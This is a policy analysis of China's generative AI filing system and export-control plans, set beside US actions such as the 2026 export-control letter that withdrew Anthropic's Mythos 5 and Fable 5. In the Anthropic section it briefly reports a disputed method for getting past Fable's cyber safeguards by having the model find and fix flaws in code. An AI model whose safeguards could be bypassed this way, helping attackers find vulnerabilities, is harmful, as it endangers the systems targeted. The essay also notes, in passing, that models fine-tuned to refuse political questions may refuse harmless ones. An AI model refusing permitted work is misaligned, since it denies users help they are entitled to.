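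The planned treatment of a model taken abroad would depend as much on how the company takes it there as on the model itself. The commerce ministry explained the plan in answers to reporters, which the Chinese news site ITHome republished.

| How a covered model goes abroad | Planned treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Not an export of large-model technology |
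| As a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export of large-model technology |
| Installed on the Chinese company's own overseas cloud | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Installed on someone else's servers abroad | Licence |
| As newly published open weights | Automatic licence |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Exempting online access has a safety rationale, because the provider keeps the weights and can monitor for misuse or cut off a user. But a Chinese company that offered online access only to foreigners would need neither a filing nor an export licence, so officials would have no formal opportunity to review the service before launch.

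The planned treatment of open weights is harder to justify on safety grounds. The ministry says an automatic licence would let exports go ahead more or less as soon as a company reports them. Officials would learn about a release but apparently have little chance to refuse it, even though publishing weights is the only step in the table that nobody can reverse. ChinaTalk counts the frontier-model controls among those that seem mainly intended to protect intellectual property, which may explain why the ministries did not design them around the danger of an irreversible release. It also notes that exempting public technology gives developers a reason to rush to publish their weights before the list becomes final.

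### Registration in the meantime

Effective immediately and until the ministries issue the final list, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the proposed technologies. The requirement also covers exports already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership, and in any other case the ministry specifies. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They report the recipient, destination, technology, purpose and expected value, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Registration is only a notification and involves no known test of the model.

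Publishing weights for anyone to download does not clearly fit these categories, but companies have apparently registered such releases. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) described this as approval, which is probably too strong a word for a registration. MiniMax said it had registered some recently released and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

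Because the registrations include forthcoming models, a Chinese developer has notified the state before publishing weights. The registrations took less than a week, so the duty need not delay a release much. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out that the state media account named no model versions or destination countries. That account also does not show whether officials looked at anything beyond the forms.

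### Weaker hacking skills by choice

In the weeks after the proposal, several Chinese developers released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some cyber functions from Hy4 before its release in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights.

No law in force is known to have required these changes. The ban on exporting attack technology was still a draft, the registration duty only required companies to report exports, and the published tests for the generative AI filing do not measure hacking ability. But the developers had seen the draft, and in early November China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards. A company that expects a ban has reason to make sure its next model would comply.

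Z.AI's behaviour suggests that there were reasons besides the draft. It carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the ministries announced anything. Alibaba's decision could also have been commercial, since a company that keeps its weights can charge everyone who uses the model. Alibaba may also have avoided needing an export licence, because the ministry does not plan to control online access.

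Removing hacking material from the training data should be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because an attacker with the weights would have to supply the missing knowledge. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, calls the method a good but imperfect balance of cost and effectiveness. Ding and Anderson cite no independent measurements of how much hacking ability the new models lost, and the developers are free to restore that ability in their next release.

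Chinese officials could make such precautions compulsory by adding cyber tests to the filing. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan says Beijing has already built the machinery to handle AI-enabled cyberattacks "about as smoothly as a country can". He may well be right about chatbots and other public services in China. For published weights, officials would also have to require the tests before the weights are uploaded, but the ministries' draft would give those releases a licence automatically.

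## Time, cost and the regulator's capacity

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered their exports in less than a week. A generative AI filing can take months, and by autumn 2026 the CAC was completing more than 60 a month.

### How many filings, and how fast

In the latest count, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications or functions had completed the lighter registration by 31 October 2026 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 20 November 2026).

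*Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the CAC's early totals as 64 filings by December 2023, 188 by August 2024 and 302 by December 2024, though Bit Wise has 190 for August. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for 2025. For 2026, Digital Policy Alert covers January to April, and two short Yicai news items cover May to August. *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports a total of 988 filings by 30 June, and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports another 124 in July and August.

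| Period | New filings | Filings per month | New application registrations | Total filings at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to August 2024 | 124 | about 16 | n/a | 188 |
| August to December 2024 | 114 | about 29 | n/a | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 330 | 748 |
| January and February 2026 | 48 | 24 | 46 | 796 |
| March and April 2026 | 72 | 36 | 49 | 868 |
| May and June 2026 | 120 | 60 | 68 | 988 |
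| July and August 2026 | 124 | 62 | 133 | 1,112 |
| September and October 2026 | 133 | 67 | 224 | 1,245 |

Between August 2024 and June 2026 the CAC completed 800 filings, or about 36 a month. The rate jumped to around 60 a month in May 2026 and stayed there. The CAC completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

These figures don't show how long anyone waited. When the queue is stable, the number of applications under review equals the number that arrive each month multiplied by the average review time in months. With 60 applications arriving and 60 leaving each month, about 30 are under review at any time if the average review takes two weeks, and 360 if it takes six months. The CAC's notices would look the same in both cases because they give neither the number of applications under review nor how long reviews take.

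The totals are also a poor measure of the industry's size, because they equal neither the number of models developed nor the number of companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

Outsiders can infer little about rejected or stalled applications, as an estimate from 2024 shows. According to Bit Wise, the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China that May, of which about 45 per cent had completed the filing. Officials were not necessarily holding back all of the other 55 per cent, or nearly 170 models, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had filed, about 56 per cent of the remaining models had completed the filing, and some of those that had not may have been for business customers only.

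### Did the lighter procedure relieve the CAC?

The CAC was reportedly overloaded with filings when it promised in 2024 to simplify them. That spring, according to Bit Wise, it had already relaxed the security assessments that companies needed before sending data abroad, partly because officials could not keep up with those applications either.

Local CAC offices handle application registration, which has helped by keeping these products off the national list of filings. The local offices completed 224 registrations in September and October 2026. If all of those products had needed a full filing, there would have been 357 filings in those two months instead of 133. The difference is an upper limit on the work saved, because many small developers would probably have dropped their products rather than go through the full procedure.

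But most of this relief is recent. In 2025 the CAC completed more filings than the local offices completed registrations, and registrations overtook filings only in July and August 2026. The number of full filings kept rising throughout, so the lighter procedure has handled a large share of the new demand without reducing the old workload.

Registering applications may have added to the work of the busiest local offices, which also receive the full filings. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that by January the capital had more than 200 filed models, or 30 per cent of the national total, and 147 registered applications. If Beijing also accounted for 30 per cent of the 446 filings in 2025, its office dealt with about 11 filings a month.

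The CAC nearly doubled its output in 2026, and how it did so matters to anyone who wants to copy the system. It may have hired more testers, or applicants may have come better prepared after the national standard took effect in November 2025. Officials may also have started to look less closely at material that Pi and colleagues already doubted officials could fully verify. The first two explanations would show that a regulator can expand its capacity quickly, while the third would mean that the CAC increased its output without expanding its capacity.

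### What a filing costs a company

Companies complain most about the waiting time, and the evidence on how long it lasts is limited but consistent. Sabio says that a full filing can take several months, particularly if officials ask for repeated tests or corrections, which fits Sheehan's account.

While it waits, a company can improve the model, sell to business customers, or launch abroad first, as Bit Wise suggested some would. It can also begin the paperwork before its product is finished. According to Pi and colleagues, DeepSeek's first entry in the algorithm register appeared in June 2024, seven months before the launch of the model that made it famous. This registration was only the easy procedure, however.

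There seem to be no published figures for what the preparation costs, but the staff time can be roughly estimated. If a company follows NetEase's advice and builds a bank of 10,000 test questions, and a reviewer takes two minutes to judge each answer, one complete run takes about 333 hours, or eight weeks of one person's time. If officials then ask for more fine-tuning, the company may have to repeat much of this. Classifiers can cut the hours, and the company may check only a sample. Even so, the amount of work depends little on how many customers the company has. It would be negligible for Alibaba but would occupy a tenth of a ten-person start-up's staff for two months.

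Small companies can therefore be expected to bear a heavier burden relative to their size. The data that might test this come from the older algorithm register. Pi and colleagues found 3,787 registered entities in November 2025, 76 per cent of which had only one entry. The five entities with the most entries, led by Tencent with 33 and ByteDance with 23, had 105 between them, less than 2 per cent of all entries. Pi and colleagues conclude that most participants are small.

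They are probably right, though the number of entries is a crude measure of size, since DeepSeek has only two. And a large number of easy filings doesn't show that small companies can afford the hard one. Some companies may also have registered for the money, because Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, which may be more than the paperwork costs.

Application registration spares a small company most of this burden, but only if it gives up training or fine-tuning a model of its own.

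### Updates and training data

Chinese companies update their models often, so a strict duty to repeat the assessment could cost them more over time than the first filing. Providers must also report changes to their filed information within ten working days, according to Pi and colleagues.

But the notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for September and October 2026 lists only one service whose filing information had changed. The list had 1,112 services at the start of that period, and it is hard to believe that only one of them had an important update in two months. Companies may submit reassessments that the CAC doesn't announce, or file a new version as a new service, which would then appear among the 133 new filings. Or they may decide that hardly any of their updates are important. If so, the duty adds very little to their work, and officials have tested many models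 that the public no longer uses.

The burden of restrictions on training data is the hardest to measure. A developer that rejects a website because more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" also loses the rest, some of which might have been useful. Fine-tuning a model to refuse political questions could also make it refuse harmless ones, although the standard's test for excessive refusals should limit this.

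To measure how much the restrictions reduce quality, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without them, and compare the results on non-political tasks. Few companies would pay for that at the scale of a leading model. The popularity of Chinese models abroad suggests that the damage to coding and other commercial work is tolerable. It is much weaker evidence about history, law or current affairs, where the restrictions are likely to do the most harm. If companies conceal forbidden data, as the technology worker in Beijing told Bit Wise they can, the restrictions do less damage than they appear to.

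### ERNIE Bot

Baidu announced ERNIE Bot, its rival to ChatGPT, in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August. Critics of licensing could fairly describe this as a delay of more than five months in a fast-moving market.

However, the Interim Measures took effect only on 15 August, so Baidu spent most of the five months waiting for rules rather than for a decision under them. Baidu could not know that regulators would relax the April draft. It also had its own reasons to keep working on the product, so five months is closer to an upper limit on the regulatory delay than to an estimate of it.

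Still, officials seem to have had more influence over the date than Baidu did. According to Zhang, 11 companies received approval on the same day. They are unlikely to have all been ready at once, so some probably finished earlier and had to wait for the batch.

A country that introduces compulsory review now might impose the same kind of delay on its first applicants. Companies would have to prepare for a test before they knew what was in it. Publishing the standard well before review becomes compulsory would avoid some of the delay. In China, TC260 published its first finished test requirements only in February 2024, six months after the Measures took effect.

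### Apple Intelligence

Apple's experience looks much worse. Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, came out in the United States in October 2024. *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the first features would reach Chinese users about two years later. Apple was still testing the software on 1 December 2026, and the public release was due that month, according to Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026).

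Several things delayed Apple's AI features in China. The features briefly went live there in March 2026 before they had been approved, so some version evidently worked by then. In the 17 months before that, Apple looked for Chinese partners and trained a separate model for China with Alibaba's help. Apple had to do much of this because of China's restrictions on foreign AI technology, which are separate from the filing requirement.

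Apple completed the filing for iPhones on 8 July, about four months after the accidental launch, as United Daily News' *蘋果AI進入大陸有譜？* (2026) reported. Those four months are the period most likely to have been spent waiting for the CAC, but Apple may have changed the product during that time, and its application date is not public.

A company can pass the content review and still be months away from a launch. In Apple's case, another five months will have passed before the release. ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) says that Apple also needed permits from the industry ministry to add Alibaba's models to its phones, and that the ministry granted them only shortly before mid-October. Tablets and laptops required a further registration, which Shanghai's internet regulator announced on 9 November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers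 with Chinese regulator* (2026).

Chinese customers will also get fewer features than American ones. The release leaves out Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant. ChinaTechNews reports that it will lack the Image Playground app and that its text-generation tools will be limited.

Hindustan Times' *Alibaba Qwen and Baidu* quotes an analyst's estimate that owners of close to 95 million iPhones in China that can run Apple Intelligence have been waiting for AI services. They could already install chatbots from Baidu, DeepSeek and others, so the loss from the delay fell mainly on Apple. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to figures that ABC Color cites. Apple's Chinese competitors vivo and OPPO had models on the CAC's first consolidated list in April 2024, months before Apple Intelligence was released in any country.

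### Why the gap with American models can't settle the matter

Advocates of review often point to how closely Chinese models follow American ones instead of adding up these costs. But observers disagree about the size of the gap. In July 2026 Hindustan Times described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a match for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while a contributor to ChinaFile thought the gap was widening. Even an exact figure would not help much, because several factors affect the gap at once, and some widen it while others narrow it.

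China's shortages of advanced chips and capital widen the gap, while its engineering talent and copying narrow it. A developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a method known as distillation, and can learn from published research which ideas work. This saves much of the cost of discovering them independently. If regulation had delayed Chinese developers by six months and copying had saved them six, the gap would be the same as if neither had happened.

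The usual comparisons of Chinese and American models mostly do not measure the delay that the filing causes. Researchers abroad test a Chinese model by downloading its weights or using a foreign service, and neither requires the filing. A chatbot could wait four months for approval in China while its underlying model was already on the international rankings.

Waiting for approval doesn't stop a laboratory from training its next model. If a company finishes a model every six months and each one waits three months for approval, the public in China still gets a new model every six months, but each arrives three months later than it could have. Research slows only if the company loses revenue or useful feedback from customers, or has to move good engineers from research to compliance. These effects may be small for a rich company, but they could easily bankrupt a start-up with three months of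 money left.

A better test of the delay would compare launch dates for the same product in China and elsewhere, and then separate products that needed a full filing from similar ones that did not. Application dates would be even more useful. The CAC has them and could publish them without revealing anything about a company's model.

### A few developers instead of a thousand services

American proposals mostly concern the most powerful models, so a US regulator would have far fewer cases than the CAC. If six developers each released four such models a year, it would conduct 24 reviews a year, compared with the 446 filings the CAC completed in 2025. CAISI already works at close to that pace. It began testing models in 2024 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, although these surely varied in depth.

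If each review took 30 days, the period in Trump's June order, the agency would have an average of two models under review at a time. But releases don't arrive evenly. If they came at random, the agency would have five or more models under review about 5 per cent of the time. In practice it would happen more often, because rival companies like to answer each other's releases within days. An agency with enough staff for two reviews would then have to make companies wait or do the work badly, just when the commercial pressure was greatest.

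Each review would also demand much more of the staff, because testing for hacking or biological risks takes specialists, whom AI companies also want to hire. The CAC nearly doubled its output in a year, but an agency doing this kind of testing could not easily do the same.

Application registration, the CAC's preferred way of reducing its workload, would also be less useful. It works because many products can depend on one approved model, and a regulator with only a few models to review would have little to divert from full review.

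The number of updates could matter more than the number of developers. If the six developers each updated their best model once a month and every update needed a 30-day review, the agency would have 72 reviews a year and six under way at any time. Each company would always be waiting for an approval, because its next update would be ready as soon as the last one had cleared. So a law would have to specify which changes are large enough to need a new review. Developers that can decide this for themselves will tend to judge their changes too small to need one. The CAC's notice includes only one changed filing, which suggests that Chinese companies may have done the same.

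Staff and paperwork would be a minor expense for the developers. Delay would hurt them much more, particularly if a competitor not covered by the law could release during those 30 days. A fixed deadline would at least let them plan for the delay, which applicants in China can't do.

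## Political control, industry influence and scope drift

An applicant that can't predict when officials will decide has good reason to keep them happy. Critics of licensing often call this "capture", a word they use for at least three problems. Officials may use the review for political ends, companies may shape it to suit themselves (regulatory capture in the usual sense), or it may grow beyond the risks or powers it was set up for (scope drift). Each problem leaves different evidence, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, frequent meetings between companies and officials help keep the rules realistic but also give companies more chances to lobby.

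### Political control as the declared purpose

The clearest sign that officials had corrupted a safety review would be an unrelated political demand, such as a question about the president in a test of hacking ability. Another sign would be longer delays for companies whose owners had criticised the government.

China's review can't show the first kind of corruption, because political control is much of its declared purpose. Zhang identifies fear of losing control over public discourse as the main driver of Chinese AI regulation. In April 2018, Chinese app stores temporarily removed ByteDance's news app Toutiao for circulating inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed algorithms that recommended videos by popularity, regardless of accuracy or quality. The authorities made the company add human oversight to bring its content into line with socialist values.

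Regulators then wrote similar demands into their rules. According to Sheehan, the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to manually adjust lists of trending topics to reflect government priorities. The deep synthesis rules require generated content to "adhere to the correct political direction". Regulators already had a political test to apply when they turned to chatbots in 2023. Bit Wise calls political censorship the "bottom line" of the May 2024 draft standard.

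China's experience does show that a government that already wants to control political answers can use pre-launch review to get them.

Nobody outside the government knows whether officials also use the filing for undeclared ends, such as punishing a particular company. They have punished technology companies by other means. Zhang describes a crackdown between 2020 and 2022, before the generative AI filing existed, in which regulators imposed sanctions so quickly and erratically that they unintentionally scared off investors. If officials used the filing to punish a company today, outsiders could not tell whether the company was being punished or its chatbot kept giving the wrong answers.

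### Who softened the 2023 draft?

Industry influence is easier to look for, because the CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023 and the final text in July. The final version was less strict on nearly every point that mattered to developers. The comparison below draws partly on *China's Generative AI Interim Measures*, a guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, an American consultancy that sells help with the filing.

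| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Outputs | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
| Security assessment | Every provider | Only services that could sway or mobilise the public |
| Internal use and research | Covered, according to Tech Jacks Solutions | Exempt if the public has no access |
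| Issued by | The CAC alone | The CAC and six other government bodies |

Tech Jacks Solutions says that Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and several government research institutes pushed back against the draft. It doesn't cite their submissions, so the names are plausible but unconfirmed.

The change of authorship suggests another explanation. The final text also carried the names of the ministries for science and for industry, and of the National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates industrial policy on AI. These bodies had reason to object to rules that might hold back an industry they were supposed to promote.

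Zhang adds that the economy had entered a slump in early 2023 and that American restrictions on chip exports had made Beijing even less inclined to burden its AI companies. The state also invests in these companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. When a government shares so many interests with an industry, it may relax a rule without any lobbying. The companies probably had some influence, but the public record doesn't show how much.

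Even if companies had a lot of influence, the main change, dropping a strict rule that everything a chatbot said must be true, was hardly a scandal. No chatbot could have met that rule, so officials could have used it to reject any company they chose. By getting it removed, the companies helped themselves and also took away a rule the regulator could have used for political ends.

The companies may have gained less from the narrower assessment duty, since officials later applied it to nearly every public chatbot and added their own tests. The most important tightening of 2023 therefore happened outside the text the companies had been invited to comment on.

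### Standards and favoured companies

A company can influence a regulation long before it is drafted, as Tencent did with the term "deep synthesis". The more technical the rules become, the more regulators depend on companies to tell them what is feasible.

In April 2024, Alibaba published an article calling for a more open attitude to training data. Bit Wise reports that the company wanted regulators to avoid excessive control over that data and rely more on restricting model outputs. An Alibaba white paper from that February had argued that content security risks come largely from users who deliberately provoke bad answers, which would make developers less to blame.

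The 2025 standard moved somewhat in Alibaba's direction by dropping the ban on training with information that China blocks, though nothing shows that Alibaba's article was the reason. The article did not challenge political control, since it named national security as a red line that looser data rules should not cross. Chinese companies can apparently argue in public about how to carry out the controls, but this is no evidence that they can oppose the controls themselves.

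Companies' role in drafting the TC260 standard is harder to trace, and Bit Wise's account of the standard names no drafters. Chinese national standards normally list the organisations that drafted them, but such a list doesn't show which clauses a company asked for or whether it got them. Comments on successive drafts, with TC260's replies, would be much better evidence.

The written tests don't set an easier pass mark for large companies. But large companies benefit from the system, because every small company that avoids the full filing through application registration becomes a customer, or at least a user, of another company's approved model. This could be a side effect of a sensible attempt to reduce paperwork. To find out whether officials favour large companies, a researcher would need the application and approval dates of large and small ones.

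The unequal treatment of foreign models is much clearer. In February 2023, before China had any rules specifically for generative AI, the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, even through other companies' apps. TC260's 2024 clause requiring services to use filed foundation models, which has since been dropped, may have been less strict than it looked. According to Bit Wise, some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get approval for a service based on an unfiled foreign model if it fine-tuned the model enough.

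Chinese developers gain from these barriers, but that doesn't prove they asked for them. A government worried about public discourse would have wanted to keep ChatGPT out even if China had no chatbot companies to protect.

### From registration to testing

In March 2022, a company had to register a recommendation algorithm within ten working days after launching it, but by the following year a company with its own chatbot had to let officials test it before launch. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Jingtian & Gongcheng, whom Zhang cites, wrote in October 2023 that the new security assessment was notably more stringent than the usual one for online services and required detailed information and considerable time.

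The algorithm registry made this expansion easier. Sheehan praised it in 2023 as reusable "scaffolding" that would help regulators build each new set of rules. He meant this as a lesson for other countries, and it is a good one, but a reusable registry also makes it easier to add requirements that nobody planned. Once companies have accounts on a government website and officials are used to reading their reports, regulators can ask for one more document without creating a new institution.

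Officials' powers grew, but the purpose of the rules changed little. Some of the additions that served other aims were improvements, such as users' right to turn off recommendations.

The review has also narrowed in some ways. In 2024, TC260 removed its reference to catastrophic risks, and local offices now handle many products through the lighter procedure. This weakens the idea that any review must keep growing, although one country's experience over four years can't settle it.

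The published rules don't show how testing before launch became compulsory. Senior officials may have ordered it, or the local officials handling the first applications may have been too nervous to approve a chatbot they hadn't tried. If testing came from a central order, lawmakers in other countries could prevent something similar by limiting what the head of an agency may order. If it came from nervous local officials, lawmakers would also need to protect officials from blame when something goes wrong with a product they approved within the rules.

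### How discretion hides the evidence

Officials' broad discretion accounts for much of what is unknown about the Chinese review. Without published tests, a company can't show that officials asked more of it than of a competitor. Unwritten and changing pass marks give an advantage to companies that talk to officials every week. Without a list of refusals, nobody can check whether the companies the CAC held back had anything in common.

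The route of appeal is also uncertain. Chinese law lets companies ask a higher authority to reconsider some administrative decisions, or challenge them in court, but a request for more fine-tuning may not count as an administrative decision. Zhang notes that long legislative processes and judicial oversight often force American and European regulators to move more slowly than Chinese ones.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the CAC published its questions, companies would train their chatbots to answer exactly those questions, and a government that tested for help with biological weapons would have even more reason to keep its questions secret. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the pass mark, the number of applications they had held back and the average waiting time. They could also confidentially tell each refused company why it was refused.

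### The letter to Anthropic

The United States had no licensing law for AI models in June 2026, but its officials still took two models off the market.

The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

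In May, Trump called off the signing of his order on voluntary testing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that without an orderly process, the White House would respond to the next AI scare with whatever it could put together under pressure, "a recipe for overreach". Ten days after Trump signed the revised order, which ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic.

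The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block cyberattacks. Anthropic had released Fable three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), groups including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent a total of thousands of hours helping to test those safeguards before the launch.

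In a letter received at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way of checking its users' nationality, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

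The two sides later gave very different accounts of the reason. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. In his account, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. The government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also blamed the company's response to the reported weakness.

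Anthropic said the method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, hardly any company could release a new frontier model. The public evidence isn't enough to decide between the two accounts.

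Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The government doesn't have to publish the letter or consult anyone first. It had used the same kind of letter in April 2025 to stop Nvidia selling certain chips to China. Rozenshtein says the Anthropic letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

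Lawyers disagreed about whether this was legal. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical, because someone who types a question into a chatbot never receives the model itself. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers. The article doubts that this would persuade a court, because export rules don't count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from the program to its source code. The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, although it relied on a rule about military intelligence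 in a limited group of countries, including China and Russia.

No court decided the question. The legal technology company Legion sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case in early July, after the Commerce Department withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The department first eased the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos to named organisations (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

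Anthropic had to make a commitment in return for the lifting of US export controls. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as saying that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. Within 18 days, a dispute about a weakness in one model had given officials a role in the release of Anthropic's future models.

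### Retaliation or a safety measure?

Some evidence suggests the government was punishing a company it disliked. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking capabilities. A bipartisan group of House members asked whether rival companies should expect the same treatment, as Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post.

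Other evidence fits a real fear of cyberattacks. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little obvious reason to damage it. One official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. The model returned in under three weeks. Although OpenAI was on better terms with the White House, it also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both motives may have been at work, but because the letter gave no reasons, outsiders have no good way to separate them.

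The letter's informality also gave officials more freedom than a formal licence procedure would have. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but don't have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement. China's filing procedure gives Chinese officials similar freedom.

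### Is a statute safer?

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* warns that the government can now turn export controls against any AI company that becomes "inconvenient", without having to show any harm. The institute concludes that such a power will be used again whoever is president. Kessler's testimony supports this. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary programme, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

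Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* draws the opposite lesson from the same events. It argues that the United States now has a licensing regime anyway, and that it is the worst kind because officials step in after release and without agreed thresholds. Rozenshtein and Anthropic both want Congress to set standards and a process for blocking dangerous models. Graylin and Rosenwasser would also rather regulate AI at home than rely on export controls.

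Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, which opposes licensing, predicts that companies will be so eager for a predictable process that they accept government approval of every new model. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* also opposes licensing and raises the same concern, but it still calls on Congress to pass a law with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control. So the disagreement is less about whether to have a statute than about whether it should let the government block releases.

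The R Street Institute is probably right that officials will use any such power again. But the June letter is weak evidence against a licensing law in particular, because officials acted without one and would still have the same power if no law passed.

China's experience is also a warning for the other side, because officials built a stricter procedure outside the Interim Measures even though the measures had gone through public consultation. A statute limits officials only if a company can refuse an unwritten demand and quickly get a court to back its refusal. American courts can do this, though perhaps not quickly enough. According to the National Law Review, Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology and the Pentagon's designation date from 27 February, and a judge suspended parts of the government's action 27 days later, on 26 March. At the same speed, a ruling on the June letter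 would have come nine days after the controls ended.

Congress could shorten the wait by making such an order lapse unless a judge confirmed it within, say, a week. For now the law has moved in the other direction. In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally removed the one published export control on the weights of advanced AI models, which it had long stopped enforcing (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). Under that control, companies could at least know in advance which models were covered. The power to send private letters comes from separate provisions.

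## How Western review proposals differ from China's rules

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires developers to submit an AI model for review before release. The Commerce Department had to use an export-control letter to stop two models in June. But the White House, several members of Congress and Anthropic have drafted some form of review since May, and the European Commission gained new enforcement powers over large models in August. These texts mostly cover different dangers from the Chinese filing. They also differ from it, and from one another, in what happens when officials are late or can't decide.

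### The White House settles on 30 days

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on AI security the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly told him the industry worried that voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

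The executive order signed on 2 June cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days end when the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, decide which models the scheme covers. The NSA would use a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and officials would share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". An American developer may therefore know as little about the threshold as a Chinese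 applicant knows about the pass mark, but it can decline to take part.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. Three days after that deadline, Sen. Mark Warner's office announced that he and four other Senate Democrats were demanding to know how officials judged a model's risk (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

### From compulsory access to a charter

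The American AI Security Act would replace this voluntary scheme with a compulsory one run by the NSA. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, are sponsoring it in the House. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer told a Washington audience in November that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

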